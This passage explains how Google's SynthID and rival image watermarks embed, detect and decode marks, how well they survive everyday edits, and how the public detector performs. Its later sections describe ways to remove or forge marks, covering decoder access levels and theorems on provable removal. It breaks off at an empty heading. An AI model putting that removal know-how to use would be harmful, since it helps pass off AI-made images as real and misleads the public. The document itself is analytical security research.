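In practice, 999 images would be too few. The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, and some sets contain no high-scoring images. With 999 images, about one set in 20 would give the service an actual false positive rate above 0.3%. With 99,999, the actual rate would usually be between 0.08% and 0.12%.

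The calibration images also have to resemble the pictures people check. Holiday photographs are a poor guide to how logos, pixel art or scanned drawings will score. Developers can add such images later without retraining the decoder, which Gowal and colleagues consider useful when the mix of pictures changes or a minor fault appears. Developers can also include edited copies of the same image. This doubles the guaranteed limit on the false positive rate, for example from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the researchers never saw such an increase in practice.

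### When the decoder should give no answer

A second p-value compares the new picture with $n$ calibration images that do carry the watermark:

$$p_1(x)=\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f_0(x'_i)\le f_0(x)\big]}{n+1}$$

The $x'_i$ are the marked images, so $p_1$ is small when the new picture scores lower than almost all of them.

A service can use both p-values to limit both kinds of error if it leaves some pictures undecided. Suppose that only 0.1% of unmarked pictures score above 4, and only 0.1% of marked ones, most of them badly compressed, score below 2. The service can answer "detected" above 4, "not detected" below 2 and "unclear" in between. It then wrongly flags at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures and wrongly clears at most 0.1% of marked ones. The more the scores of the two groups overlap, the more often it has to answer "unclear".

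Google's Gemini app can also check for SynthID, and it too has a third answer, that the result is unclear. According to the app's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, this may happen because a very simple or abstract picture had too little detail to watermark, or because an AI edit was too small.

### Reading the payload

Separate detection and payload scores let a company look for a watermark without knowing which payload to expect. The bit-matching test can't do this, which is a problem when many customers share a system. If 1,000 customers each have their own random 32-bit payload, an unmarked picture has about a 5.5% chance of matching at least one of them on 27 or more bits, even if the bits behave like fair coins. To bring this chance below 0.1%, the company would have to require 30 matches, and the decoder would then miss any marked picture with more than two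 misread bits.

If detection uses a separate score, its false positive rate doesn't depend on the number of customers. But reading most of the bits correctly may not be enough to trace a picture to a customer. Gowal and colleagues therefore distinguish *bit accuracy*, the share of bits that the decoder reads correctly, from *code accuracy*, the share of marked pictures whose whole payload it reads correctly. If a decoder reads each of 136 bits correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads the whole payload correctly in only about 25% of pictures.

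The remedy is to store a shorter message with redundancy. For example, 135 of the 136 bits can hold five copies of a 27-bit number, enough to identify 134 million customers. The decoder takes a majority vote among the five copies of each bit. With 99% bit accuracy, it recovers the whole number in 99.97% of pictures. If heavy editing lowers bit accuracy to 90%, it still succeeds in about 79%, whereas it would almost never read 136 separate bits without an error. Other error-correcting codes are more efficient than repetition, but they all shorten the message to make it more reliable.

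Real errors are less evenly spread. Some bit positions can be much more reliable than others, depending on how the developers trained the network. The developers therefore need to measure the reliability of each position before deciding where to put the copies.

Conformal p-values also work for payloads. For each bit, the developers can calculate how unusual its score would be if the true value were 1, and how unusual if it were 0. They can then test each payload the company has issued and reject it if the evidence against any of its bits is strong enough. Because the right payload could fail any of the 136 tests by chance, each test needs a stricter threshold. Under a common correction, keeping the overall risk of rejecting the right payload to 1% means rejecting a payload only when some bit has a p-value below about 0.007%. P-values that low require at least 13,599 calibration images for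 each value of each bit.

A drawback of such a strict standard is that several payloads may pass the test after heavy editing, when many bit scores are close to zero. The company can make this less likely by adding redundancy, issuing only payloads that differ in many places. If more than one still passes, the service can report a watermark without naming a customer. Gowal and colleagues add that the number of payloads that pass is often a good sign of whether someone has tampered with the picture.

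### Old marks and new decoders

A company can replace its decoder at any time, but it can't recall the pictures it has already marked. Google therefore keeps strict versions of the encoder, while it can update the decoder continuously. If a certain kind of edit confuses the decoder, developers can retrain it, which may help with old pictures as well as new ones. If the watermark pattern is too easy to copy, a new encoder protects only future pictures. For this reason, Gowal and colleagues consider it more important to deal with threats that only the encoder can address.

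As encoders improve, several versions of the watermark will eventually be in circulation, and a checking service will have to look for all of them. This takes more computation and makes false positives harder to control. If a service runs five decoders, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate could reach 0.5%. Setting each decoder's rate to 0.02% would keep the total at 0.1%, but it would require at least 4,999 calibration images instead of 999, and each decoder would miss more marked images.

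A detector can save computation by running a fast but less robust decoder first. That can be enough for easy cases, such as an unedited picture with a strong mark, and a slower, more robust decoder can then process the rest.

### Finding the marked part of a picture

A single score for the whole picture doesn't distinguish a fully generated image from a photograph with an AI-made sky. To tell them apart, the decoder has to measure the watermark in different parts of the image. WAM's decoder was built to do this, and it produces a mask that maps the areas where it finds the watermark. Google's researchers used the size of the masked area as WAM's detection score in their comparison.

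Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2025), in *Where is the Watermark?*, describe a method that needs no trained network. In the version they illustrate, it works like this:

1. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 96 by 96 pixels, and each block into 144 smaller squares of 8 by 8.
2. It combines each block's average brightness with a secret key to generate a rule, which divides the possible values of a measurement into "green" (allowed) and "red" (forbidden) intervals.
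3. It measures the coarse content of each small square with a wavelet transform, a relative of the frequency transforms. If the result falls in a red interval, the encoder alters the square slightly to move it to the middle of the nearest green one.
4. The decoder generates the rule again from the brightness and the key, then counts how many measurements in the block are green.

Nearly all the measurements in a marked block are green, compared with about half in an unmarked block. If each small square supplies one independent measurement, an unmarked block will have about 72 green results out of 144, with a standard deviation of 6. A damaged marked block that still has 100 green results would be 4.7 standard deviations above that average.

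The decoder maps which blocks are watermarked, and the share of watermarked blocks is the score for the whole picture. The results for individual blocks are less reliable than this score. In one unmarked picture that Bulychev and colleagues show, the decoder labelled 8.3% of the area as watermarked. A gap in the map may mean that somebody pasted in a new object, or that the encoder was set to skip areas with little detail, where its changes might be visible.

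The best design depends on the purpose of the map. WAM is designed to preserve the mark even when an edit badly degrades the picture, which helps trace the picture's origin. Bulychev and colleagues designed their mark to break under severe edits, so that its absence can warn of tampering.

Very small AI edits may be impossible to find with either kind of map. In the simple correlation scheme, an edited area of 32 by 32 pixels would raise the score by only 0.8 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. Google Photos adds SynthID to pictures altered with an AI editing feature called Reimagine, but Google warns in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, may be too small to label and detect.

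### The public SynthID Detector

On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public worldwide. Journalists and researchers had been able to apply for access since May 2025. Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the site checks pictures, video and audio for SynthID marks from Google and a few partners.

Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google told Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that there is no other way in. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, the site accepts 11 image formats, including JPEG, PNG and HEIC, which many phones use. It limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking, which also makes it harder for attackers to use the tool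 for practice. The site's FAQ, which Rijo summarises, advises users to upload the best copy they can find, because heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate.

For an image, the tool gives one of two answers:

| Answer | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark detected | The picture contains a SynthID signal, so an AI model that uses SynthID probably generated or edited it | How much of the picture AI made, and what happened to the file afterwards |
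| Watermark not detected | The tool found no confident signal | Whether AI made the picture |

The tool has no "unclear" result, so it presumably reports borderline pictures as "not detected". Its negative results are therefore weaker evidence than those of a tool that can abstain.

A positive result can name the company whose AI was used. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a sample result stating that the file "was made or edited with Google AI", with a warning that the file may have changed since.

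The tool apparently doesn't show which part of an image carries the mark, although Kohli (2025) had promised in *SynthID Detector* that it would indicate the areas most likely to carry it. According to Rijo, the public version locates marks only in video and audio, and for images it reports only whether a mark is present.

According to the site's own guidance, the tool in very rare cases detects a watermark in a file that never had one, but Rijo found no error rates in its documentation. Even a low rate of false alarms would matter because, according to Constantin, Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day.

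Two weeks after the detector opened to the public, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The denials don't prove that all five results were wrong, since someone can post a picture without knowing that an assistant or a phone app has retouched it. But the case shows why people should look for the original file before relying on a positive result.

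The Gemini app's checker is a separate tool and recognises only marks from Google's own AI. If it finds no SynthID mark, Google AI may still have created or edited the picture, because a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. The app's help page includes this caveat, but overstates the result by saying that a missing mark rules out Google AI. The page also recommends cropping uploaded screenshots tightly around the picture. Wide borders would leave the picture with fewer pixels after the decoder resizes the whole screenshot.

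In the app, a chatbot reports the result, and this seems to add errors. A decoder should normally give the same file the same score each time, but Gemini's answers have varied. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about an image that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that someone had altered the image with Google's AI tools, but in the third test it answered that the image was not made with Google's AI. In July, Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, described similar contradictions about a single video file and suspected that Gemini was mixing up results within a chat.

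## What everyday editing does to the mark

Before anyone checks a picture, a messaging app may have compressed it, and someone may have cropped it or added a filter. The most detailed measurements of how well SynthID survives such edits come from its own developers. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues published a comparison of SynthID-O, the partner version with a 136-bit payload, with seven other watermarks.

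### Google's test

The researchers watermarked 10,000 photographs, each 512 by 512 pixels, from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They then applied 30 common edits in six groups: colour changes, noise, overlays such as text and logos, quality loss from processes such as compression, spatial changes such as rotation, and combinations of edits. They chose edits that anyone can make with a phone or a social media app, or that software makes automatically. They limited the strength of the edits so that human raters still judged the pictures to have reasonable quality and the same meaning.

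In the "random" setting, a program drew the strength of each edit from an allowed range, and in the "worst" setting it used the most severe strength. The researchers set one threshold per watermark for all edits, so that the false positive rate averaged 0.1% on unmarked photographs edited at the worst strengths.

The table gives true positive rates in per cent, first for random strengths and then for the worst strength. Where tied scores led the researchers to report a narrow range, the table shows its midpoint.

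| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00 / 100.00 | 81.3 / 84.0 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 99.95 / 99.8 |
| Noise | 99.98 / 99.96 | 100 / 100 | 99.1 / 97.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Overlay | 100.00 / 100.00 | 100 / 100 | 99.99 / 99.97 | 100 / 100 |
| Quality | 99.99 / 99.99 | 99.97 / 99.4 | 99.99 / 99.98 | 100 / 100 |
| Spatial | 99.98 / 99.97 | 84.3 / 76.0 | 67.6 / 51.7 | 25.5 / 15.6 |
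| Combination | 99.96 / 98.06 | 96.1 / 56.0 | 84.8 / 31.2 | 49.7 / 27.5 |
| All edits | 99.98 / 99.72 | 90.62 / 83.37 | 88.8 / 76.8 | 72.5 / 66.7 |

SynthID-O's decoder missed the watermark in about 0.02% of edited copies when the edits were applied at random strengths, and in about 0.28% at the worst strengths. WAM, the best rival, missed more than 9% at random strengths and almost 17% at the worst.

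SynthID-O failed rarely, and mostly on combinations of edits. Judging by the group averages, only about four of the edits were combinations, but they caused about 95% of its misses at the worst strengths.

StegaStamp and WAM did slightly better than SynthID-O on noise, and StegaStamp had a perfect score on quality losses. But after spatial edits, StegaStamp's decoder found only about a quarter of the marks.

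### Why moving pixels does so much harm

The simple correlation scheme described earlier shows why noise is fairly harmless. The decoder already has to detect the mark against the picture's own variation, which has a standard deviation of 40 grey levels. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels, enough to look like heavy grain, raises the total only to about 44.7, because the variances of independent sources add. The mark then stands out by 11.4 standard deviations instead of 12.8.

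Compression can do more damage because it removes part of the pattern, but what remains is still in the right place. If an encoder puts its mark in the coarser components of the picture and compression halves the mark's strength, the mark still stands out by 6.4 standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance.

Rotation leaves nearly all of the pattern in the picture but moves it. Turning a 512-by-512 picture by one degree, which a viewer would hardly notice, moves pixels near the middle of each edge by about 4.5 pixels. Only the pixels in a central square of about 57 by 57 stay within half a pixel of their old positions. That square is just over 1% of the picture, so the simple decoder's score falls from 12.8 standard deviations to less than 0.2.

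Training can make a decoder robust to movement, but mainly to the kinds of movement it was trained on. StegaStamp was trained on camera tilt, and a mirror image or a quarter turn moves most pixels much further than a tilt does. This probably explains why its decoder read only 61.7% of payload bits correctly after spatial edits at random strengths, when guessing would give 50%. The score would be roughly the same if the decoder read a quarter of the pictures almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest.

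Gowal and colleagues complain that earlier tests often missed such weaknesses. For example, the tests of Gaussian Shading left out rotations and flips. Many researchers also test each edit at a single, fairly severe strength, which isn't always the hardest, because neural networks may handle a small rotation worse than a quarter turn.

SynthID-O handles spatial edits better than noise. Its decoder read 99.8% of payload bits correctly after the worst spatial edits and 97.6% after the worst noise. This makes sense because the system has largely solved the alignment problem, so the decoder can still read nearly all of the pattern after a rotation, whereas noise permanently obscures some of the signal.

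### Why combinations are worse

Each edit reduces a watermark's safety margin. Suppose a picture is marked with the simple scheme, then someone crops it to a quarter of its area and a website compresses it, halving the mark's strength. Suppose also that the decoder knows where in the original the cropped piece came from. Either edit alone would reduce the mark from 12.8 to 6.4 standard deviations, which is still easy to detect. Together they reduce it to 3.2. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of about 3.1, so the decoder would miss almost half of the pictures edited this way.

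In practice the decoder isn't given the position, and compression also weakens the signal it could use to find it. This may be why VideoSeal 1.0 found fewer than a third of the marks after the worst combinations, even though it handled quality losses almost perfectly and half of the worst spatial edits.

### The payload fails first

A decoder can combine evidence from the whole picture to detect a mark, but to read the payload it has to divide that evidence among many bits. After the worst combinations of edits, SynthID-O's decoder still detected 98.06% of the marks but read only 89.5% of the bits correctly, an average of about 14 wrong bits out of 136.

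If those errors were spread evenly, even a 27-bit customer number stored in five copies would be lost in nearly a quarter of pictures. A company might then know that a badly damaged picture carries its watermark but not which customer made it.

The researchers also tried to detect SynthID-O's mark by counting matching payload bits, as they did for most of the other watermarks. After the worst combinations of edits, this method missed about 8% of the marks, four times as many as the separate detection score missed. Individual bits had become unreliable while the overall evidence for a watermark was still strong.

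### How far to trust the results

Google's researchers tested their own product with edits they chose themselves. They describe listing, implementing and tuning relevant edits as a key part of building SynthID, so SynthID-O was probably trained on edits much like those in the test. They ran the rival watermarks with default settings and considered other developers' lists of edits incomplete. The results are therefore good evidence that SynthID-O can handle the edits its developers thought of, but weaker evidence about how it handles other edits.

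SynthID-O also kept its lead when the researchers repeated the test at each watermark's own working size. The original picture size might have favoured SynthID-O, which works at 512 by 512 pixels, while most of its rivals work at 256 by 256. In the repeated test, WAM fell to 82.3% at random strengths, and VideoSeal 1.0 became the runner-up with about 86.7%. In another test, the researchers kept the photographs at their original sizes, which averaged 469 by 387 pixels. SynthID-O still detected more than 97% of the marks at the worst strengths, and its lead grew slightly.

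Outside raters in Google's visibility study found the fewest added artifacts in SynthID-O's pictures, which suggests that its advantage didn't come from a more visible mark, either. Its lead of 16 percentage points at the worst edit strengths is also too large to dismiss as an effect of small choices in the test. The exact figure of 99.98% is less certain, because it depends on which edits were averaged and how strong they were.

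The false positive rate is an average too. If one kind of edit caused false alarms in 3% of unmarked photographs and the other 29 caused none, the average would still be 0.1%. Google's tables give no false positive rates for individual edits, so readers can't rule out such a problem.

### An older scheme does well too

A watermark may not need a neural network to survive edits that leave the pixels in place. Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken-Arrows, a classical scheme from 2008, with two trained watermarks, VideoSeal and TrustMark. They used photographs 1,024 pixels square and set a false positive rate of one in a million, much stricter than Google's.

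They tried ordinary processing that changes pixel values, such as compression, sharpening and brightness adjustment. Only JPEG compression at a quality setting of 5 affected the detectors. The scale goes up to 100, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) uses a setting of 80 to imitate the most common compression on the web. At a setting of 5, TrustMark did badly, while VideoSeal and Broken-Arrows were robust. VideoSeal was marginally better than Broken-Arrows.

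Google's comparison included no classical scheme, so it can't show that training makes SynthID-O robust to noise or compression. Several other trained watermarks also scored close to 100% on those edits. The large differences were in combinations of edits and in spatial edits, which Gesny and Giboulot left out. StegaStamp's results show that a well-known watermark can lack protection against spatial edits, even if designers can add it to any scheme.

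The comparison also tested only detection. Broken-Arrows carries no payload, while the trained watermarks are designed mainly to carry a long one. A company that only needs to know whether its mark is present could reasonably consider Broken-Arrows, the older scheme, but the version tested cannot identify customers.

### SynthID in circulation

Google's published rates are for SynthID-O, but the public mostly encounters the version in Google's own products. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that the mark is meant to remain readable after cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. The independent evidence that it does consists mostly of individual cases.

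In July 2026, a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely on social media. Snopes fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in it, which eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) calls an unusual real-world demonstration. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms.

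The Intercept got a similar result in January, when it examined a White House picture of an arrested woman who appeared to be crying. Her lawyer, who was present at the arrest, said she had not cried. Gemini reported a SynthID mark in two JPEG copies of the picture, and Google confirmed that its system had detected one. Google's confirmation is stronger evidence than Gemini's answer, because Gemini later contradicted itself about the picture.

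These cases show that the deployed mark can survive ordinary sharing, but not how often it does, because a picture becomes a news story when somebody finds the mark. If an edit has destroyed the mark, the checker reports no watermark, just as it would for a picture that never had one. The small posting test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which signals readable by Google's and OpenAI's tools survived, is better in this respect because the researchers knew beforehand which files carried machine-readable signs.

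The checking tool has also limited hands-on tests. In November 2025, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that everyone could now check images there. The separate detector website was still in a restricted trial in July 2026, when, according to Lead Stories (2026), even journalists had to join a waiting list. Most people could therefore test SynthID only through Gemini, which sometimes gave contradictory answers. If Gemini found a mark before a crop and none afterwards, the crop might have destroyed the mark or Gemini might have made a mistake. A careful tester would repeat each check in a new chat and include some pictures without a mark.

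Testers can learn little about rare failures from a small test, even if the result is perfect. If somebody edits 20 marked pictures and the tool finds the mark in all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To confirm a miss rate of no more than 0.02%, the figure for SynthID-O, a tester would need about 15,000 pictures without a miss. The public detector's daily limit and ban on automated checks prevent most outsiders from running a test that large.

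*Beyond Generation* (2026), a paper on detecting fake faces, is less favourable. It cites a study by Han and colleagues as finding that basic alterations can cause SynthID's signal to deteriorate, but it gives no detection rates. Almost any edit weakens a watermark, so users need to know how often the score falls below the threshold.

### Screenshots and very small pictures

A screenshot makes a new picture from what the screen displays, usually at a different size. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* imitates one by shrinking a picture to 75% of its width and height, compressing it at a JPEG quality of 70 and enlarging it again. The shrinking discards 44% of the pixels, but this may have little effect on a decoder that works at a small size. A picture 1,536 pixels wide would still be 1,152 pixels wide after shrinking, and a decoder like SynthID-O's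 would reduce it to 512 anyway.

Capturing anything else on the screen is a bigger problem. For example, a square picture might fill the width of a phone screenshot that is 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. If the decoder resizes the whole screenshot to 512 by 512 pixels, the picture becomes 512 pixels wide but only 230 high. It then has less than half the pixels it would have if it filled the frame, and its watermark pattern is squashed. Cropping screenshots tightly, as Google advises, avoids both problems.

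A very small picture has too few pixels to average over. In the simple scheme, a 64-by-64 icon marked at the usual strength scores only 1.6 standard deviations, about half of what a false positive rate of 0.1% requires. Shrinking a larger marked picture to that size gives an even lower score, because each pixel of the icon is then an average of 64 old ones and the random pluses and minuses mostly cancel out. Trained encoders can use coarser patterns that survive more shrinking, but Google's test with photographs of about 469 by 387 pixels doesn't show what happens to icons and thumbnails.

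### Flat colour and line art

Google lists logos in a few uniform colours, slow gradients, pixel art and sparse drawings as difficult pictures. The mark can be easy to read in an unedited flat picture, because there is hardly any variation to interfere with it. But the encoder must make the mark very faint to keep it invisible, and compression removes faint marks especially well from flat areas.

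JPEG rounds the amount of each pattern in a block to a multiple of some step, such as 10. In a flat area, the amount of a fine pattern is 0. If the watermark adds 2, the result rounds back to 0 and the mark is lost. In foliage, the amounts vary widely, and adding 2 makes about one in five round to the next multiple up, which is 10 higher. The average increase is still 2, so the decoder can recover the mark by averaging over many blocks.

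A pure white background is a further disadvantage for line art. Its pixels already have the maximum value of 255, so the encoder can only darken them, and the simple pattern loses half its strength. Saving a drawing or logo with only 16 colours can remove the rest, because the program replaces each pixel with the nearest of those colours, which cancels a change of one or two levels.

The encoder has fewer places to hide a signal in black-and-white photographs. They have plenty of texture, but a slight colour shift that nobody would notice in a colour picture can appear in them as a tint.

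Google's visibility test included many such pictures, but its robustness test used only photographs, which the researchers consider the most likely source of misinformation. They published no detection rates for logos, drawings or pixel art. This gap is significant because forged letters and fake screenshots of text conversations also consist mostly of flat colour and thin lines. If an encoder skips nearly uniform images to avoid visible damage, the decoder will find no watermark even in unedited copies.

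## Deliberate removal and forgery

Everyday edits are made without regard to the watermark, so a decoder only has to withstand them on average, but an adversary chooses a change because it affects the mark. Suppose someone adds a second, unrelated pattern of +1s and −1s to a 512-by-512 picture marked with the simple correlation scheme. The correlation typically shifts by only 1/512, or about 0.002, because the products mostly cancel out. If someone who knows the owner's pattern subtracts it, the correlation drops by 1, to the level of an unmarked picture. Both changes alter every pixel by one grey level, which is too little for a viewer to notice.

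An adversary can also keep altering a picture until the decoder misses its mark. Under everyday edits at their worst strengths, SynthID-O's decoder missed about 0.28% of marks. If someone made 1,000 altered copies of a picture, and the decoder had an independent 0.28% chance of missing the mark in each, it would miss at least one 94% of the time. Results for copies of one picture are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. But an average detection rate is a poor guide to the risk from someone who needs only one failure and can check for it.

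An adversary may attempt *removal*, altering a watermarked image so that the decoder no longer finds the mark, or *forgery*, making the decoder find a mark in an image that the watermarked generator did not make.

### SynthID's threat models

A *threat model* describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources. Gowal and colleagues treat removal and forgery as the main goals. Some attackers may first try to copy the encoder or decoder, or to discover a secret key, to make removal or forgery easier. Others may alter the payload so that a picture points to the wrong customer.

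An attacker's options depend mostly on access. With *black-box* access, an attacker can only submit images and see the detector's results. An attacker with paired images has both an original and its marked copy, which are especially revealing for a post-hoc watermark because the difference between them is the mark. With *white-box* access, an attacker has the network's full weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the decoder's score. Which attacks are practical also depends on how many queries and how much computing power the attacker can use.

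Google considered three ways to deploy SynthID, and each exposes something different:

| Deployment | What outsiders can obtain | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Google runs the encoder and decoder itself | Marked pictures, and the decoder's answers if Google offers a public checker | Smallest, because Google controls the originals, the keys and the number of queries |
| Google offers both as a service to other companies | Those companies also see originals next to marked copies | Larger, and the payload has to keep the customers apart |
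| Google publishes the encoder, the decoder or both | Full weights, or as many image pairs as anyone cares to make | Removal becomes so easy that forgery is the more important threat, and similar private models may become easier to attack |

Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they try to make the important attacks on SynthID difficult and resource-intensive. During development they tested the system against stronger attackers than they expected to meet, reasoning that a decoder that resists someone with its weights should also resist a black-box attacker, who can only query it. Training can harden a decoder, but hardening it against many threats at once either makes it less accurate or requires a more visible mark. Google therefore settled for the narrower goal of making black-box attacks too resource-intensive to carry out at scale.

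SynthID's picture-specific patterns defend against copying, but this defence is weaker for very simple pictures. If a logo sits on a pure white background, an attacker can guess what the unmarked version looked like and so has something close to a pair of marked and unmarked versions. This is another reason to leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked.

Google's other defences are secrecy and limits on queries. Both depend on restricting access to the decoder, which a public checking service has to let people use.

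### The price of a public detector

Every answer from a detector helps an honest user but may also help someone probing it for weaknesses. A precise score would help a prober most, because it would show whether a change had slightly weakened the watermark. Google's public SynthID Detector reveals less because it gives only two possible answers for an image. The limits that hinder outside testers also slow attackers.

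Gesny and Giboulot measured how much each kind of access helps an attacker remove a watermark. Their comparison of Broken-Arrows with the trained watermarks VideoSeal and TrustMark also included deliberate attacks.

An attacker with full access to the decoder removed the trained marks by changing pixels by about a quarter of a grey level, roughly an eighth of the marks' strength. Removing Broken-Arrows from every picture took changes of about 2.5 grey levels, even though the attacker had its secret key. An attacker limited to yes-or-no answers, up to 2,000 per picture, still had to change Broken-Arrows pictures more than five times as strongly as the others.

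Gesny and Giboulot attribute the gap to the way neural networks learn. A decoder trained on a finite set of images has blind spots, where a tiny change flips its answer, and anyone with the weights can find them by calculation. Trained decoders also lack a separate secret key. Under *Kerckhoffs's principle*, a rule of cryptography, a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. Broken-Arrows can follow this rule because its owner can publish the method and keep the key secret. Publishing a trained decoder leaves nothing secret, which makes its mark trivial to erase or copy.

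The advantage of Broken-Arrows shrinks when the attacker has no access to the detector. An attacker with no feedback needed changes of at least eight grey levels to remove any of the three marks. With feedback from a stand-in detector, Broken-Arrows was the most secure against faint changes, but VideoSeal was more secure when the attacker accepted changes of more than about 4.5 levels. The comparison left out SynthID, but SynthID's decoder is also a trained network, so Google has good reason not to publish it.

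Even for Broken-Arrows, the change that removed the watermark was barely stronger than the watermark itself. Several theorists have asked whether the same is true of every invisible watermark.

### Losing a faint mark in faint noise

If a watermark changes a picture imperceptibly, another imperceptible change may be enough to hide it. Two groups proved theorems based on this argument in 2023. Both analyzed adding random noise to a picture and then using a program to try to restore it. No processing can recover information about the mark that the noise has destroyed, so the noise limits every possible decoder.

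Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved that a decoder with false positive rate $\alpha$ must then have a miss rate of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-L\Delta/\sigma\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance allowed between an original and its marked copy, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. $L$ is 1 if the noise is added directly to the pixels, and can be smaller if it is added to another representation of the picture in which the marked copy is closer to the original.

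If $L\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, a decoder with a false positive rate of 0.1% must miss at least 98% of marked pictures. If the ratio is 5, the theorem guarantees a miss rate of only about 3%, which is of little use to an attacker.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, derived a similar limit from the distance between the whole population of marked images and that of unmarked ones. If $r$ is this distance relative to the noise, the miss rate and the false positive rate must add up to at least

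$$1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where erf, the Gauss error function, rises from 0 towards 1 as $r$ grows. A decoder that guesses has error rates that add up to 1. At $r=1$ the sum is at least 0.62, and at $r=6$ it only has to be 0.003.

Neither theorem shows that the restored picture will look good. A watermark can be faint at every pixel and still put the image far from the original by the theorems' measure of distance. The simple one-level pattern is invisible, but over 262,144 pixels its changes add up to a distance of 512. For $\Delta/\sigma$ to equal 1, the noise in each pixel would need a standard deviation of 512 grey levels, twice the whole range from black to white, which would leave hardly anything of the picture to restore.

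Zhao and colleagues prove that if a program can restore a noisy unmarked picture, it can restore a noisy marked copy to the same standard, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. Whether such a program exists for a given amount of noise has to be tested. In experiments on 500 photographs and 500 generated images, they removed three of four post-hoc watermarks more than 99% of the time while keeping the pictures close to the originals. This took much less noise than the theorem suggests, because real decoders are worse than the ideal one it allows for. StegaStamp, the most visible of the four, was the hardest to remove, and removing it degraded the pictures the most.

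The theorems are of little use against watermarks that change a picture a great deal. Tree-Ring affects the layout of the scene, so a marked picture may differ greatly from any unmarked counterpart. Zhao and colleagues saw such watermarks as a promising alternative. But Saberi and colleagues defeated Tree-Ring with a different method, using a collection of marked images and no access to the decoder.

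### Watermarks in the sand

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality. A *weak* watermark has to resist only a specified list of changes. The paper proves that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions, even if the owner keeps the key secret. The proof doesn't depend on how much the watermark changes the picture.

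The attack assumes that the attacker can judge whether a picture answers the prompt as well as the original does. It also assumes a source of small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many steps, can lead to a wide range of other good responses. The attacker keeps only the changes that preserve quality and repeats the process until the result hardly depends on the original picture. A decoder with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of all good pictures as watermarked, so the final picture is almost certainly one it does not flag.

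Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, partly because a model that can make good pictures can probably also judge them. Their attacker needs less computing power than the watermarked model. They tested the attack on three language-model watermarks and two image watermarks, and removed all five with only minor loss of quality.

What the theorem implies for images depends largely on what "as good" means. If the prompt was "a dog on a beach", a picture of another dog on another beach is equally good. That is enough for someone who wants any unmarked picture of a dog, but not for someone who wants to pass off one particular scene as a photograph. Because the theorem allows the content to change, it is weaker evidence about the second case. Zhang and colleagues also accept that weak watermarks remain useful, for example to make misinformation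 harder to produce.

### When more than half the code is wrong

*Watermarks in the Sand* gives no figure for how much damage a mark can take. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove one for watermarks that work by hiding a coded string. If each symbol of the string has $q$ possible values, no scheme can reliably withstand independent changes to more than a share

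$$1-\frac{1}{q}$$

of the symbols while also keeping false positives rare. For a string of bits, $q$ is 2 and the limit is one half.

To prove this, suppose an attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin flip. About half the bits stay the same by chance, but the string is now completely random. A robust decoder would have to recognise it as a damaged watermark, which it can't do while also rejecting nearly all random strings to avoid false positives. Tolerating many false positives hardly helps, since a decoder that accepts half of all random strings would still miss about half of the marks damaged this way.

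Francati and colleagues also construct codes that work at any damage rate below the limit, so the limit can't be lowered if the string keeps its length and the attacker changes each symbol independently. The limit applies to the coded symbols, which need not be pixels. If each colour value in a picture is a symbol, $q$ is 256 and the limit is 99.6%. Replacing that many values at random would destroy the picture along with the watermark.

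The limit matters more when the decoder has to reconstruct a hidden string, as with marks in a diffusion model's starting noise. Francati and colleagues tested a 2025 scheme of this kind and found that one routine edit flipped about half the bits and consistently erased the mark, while leaving the picture looking intact. This was a weakness of that scheme, not of watermarks in general. SynthID-O's decoder still read far more than half of its bits correctly after the worst everyday edits.

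### What removal leaves behind

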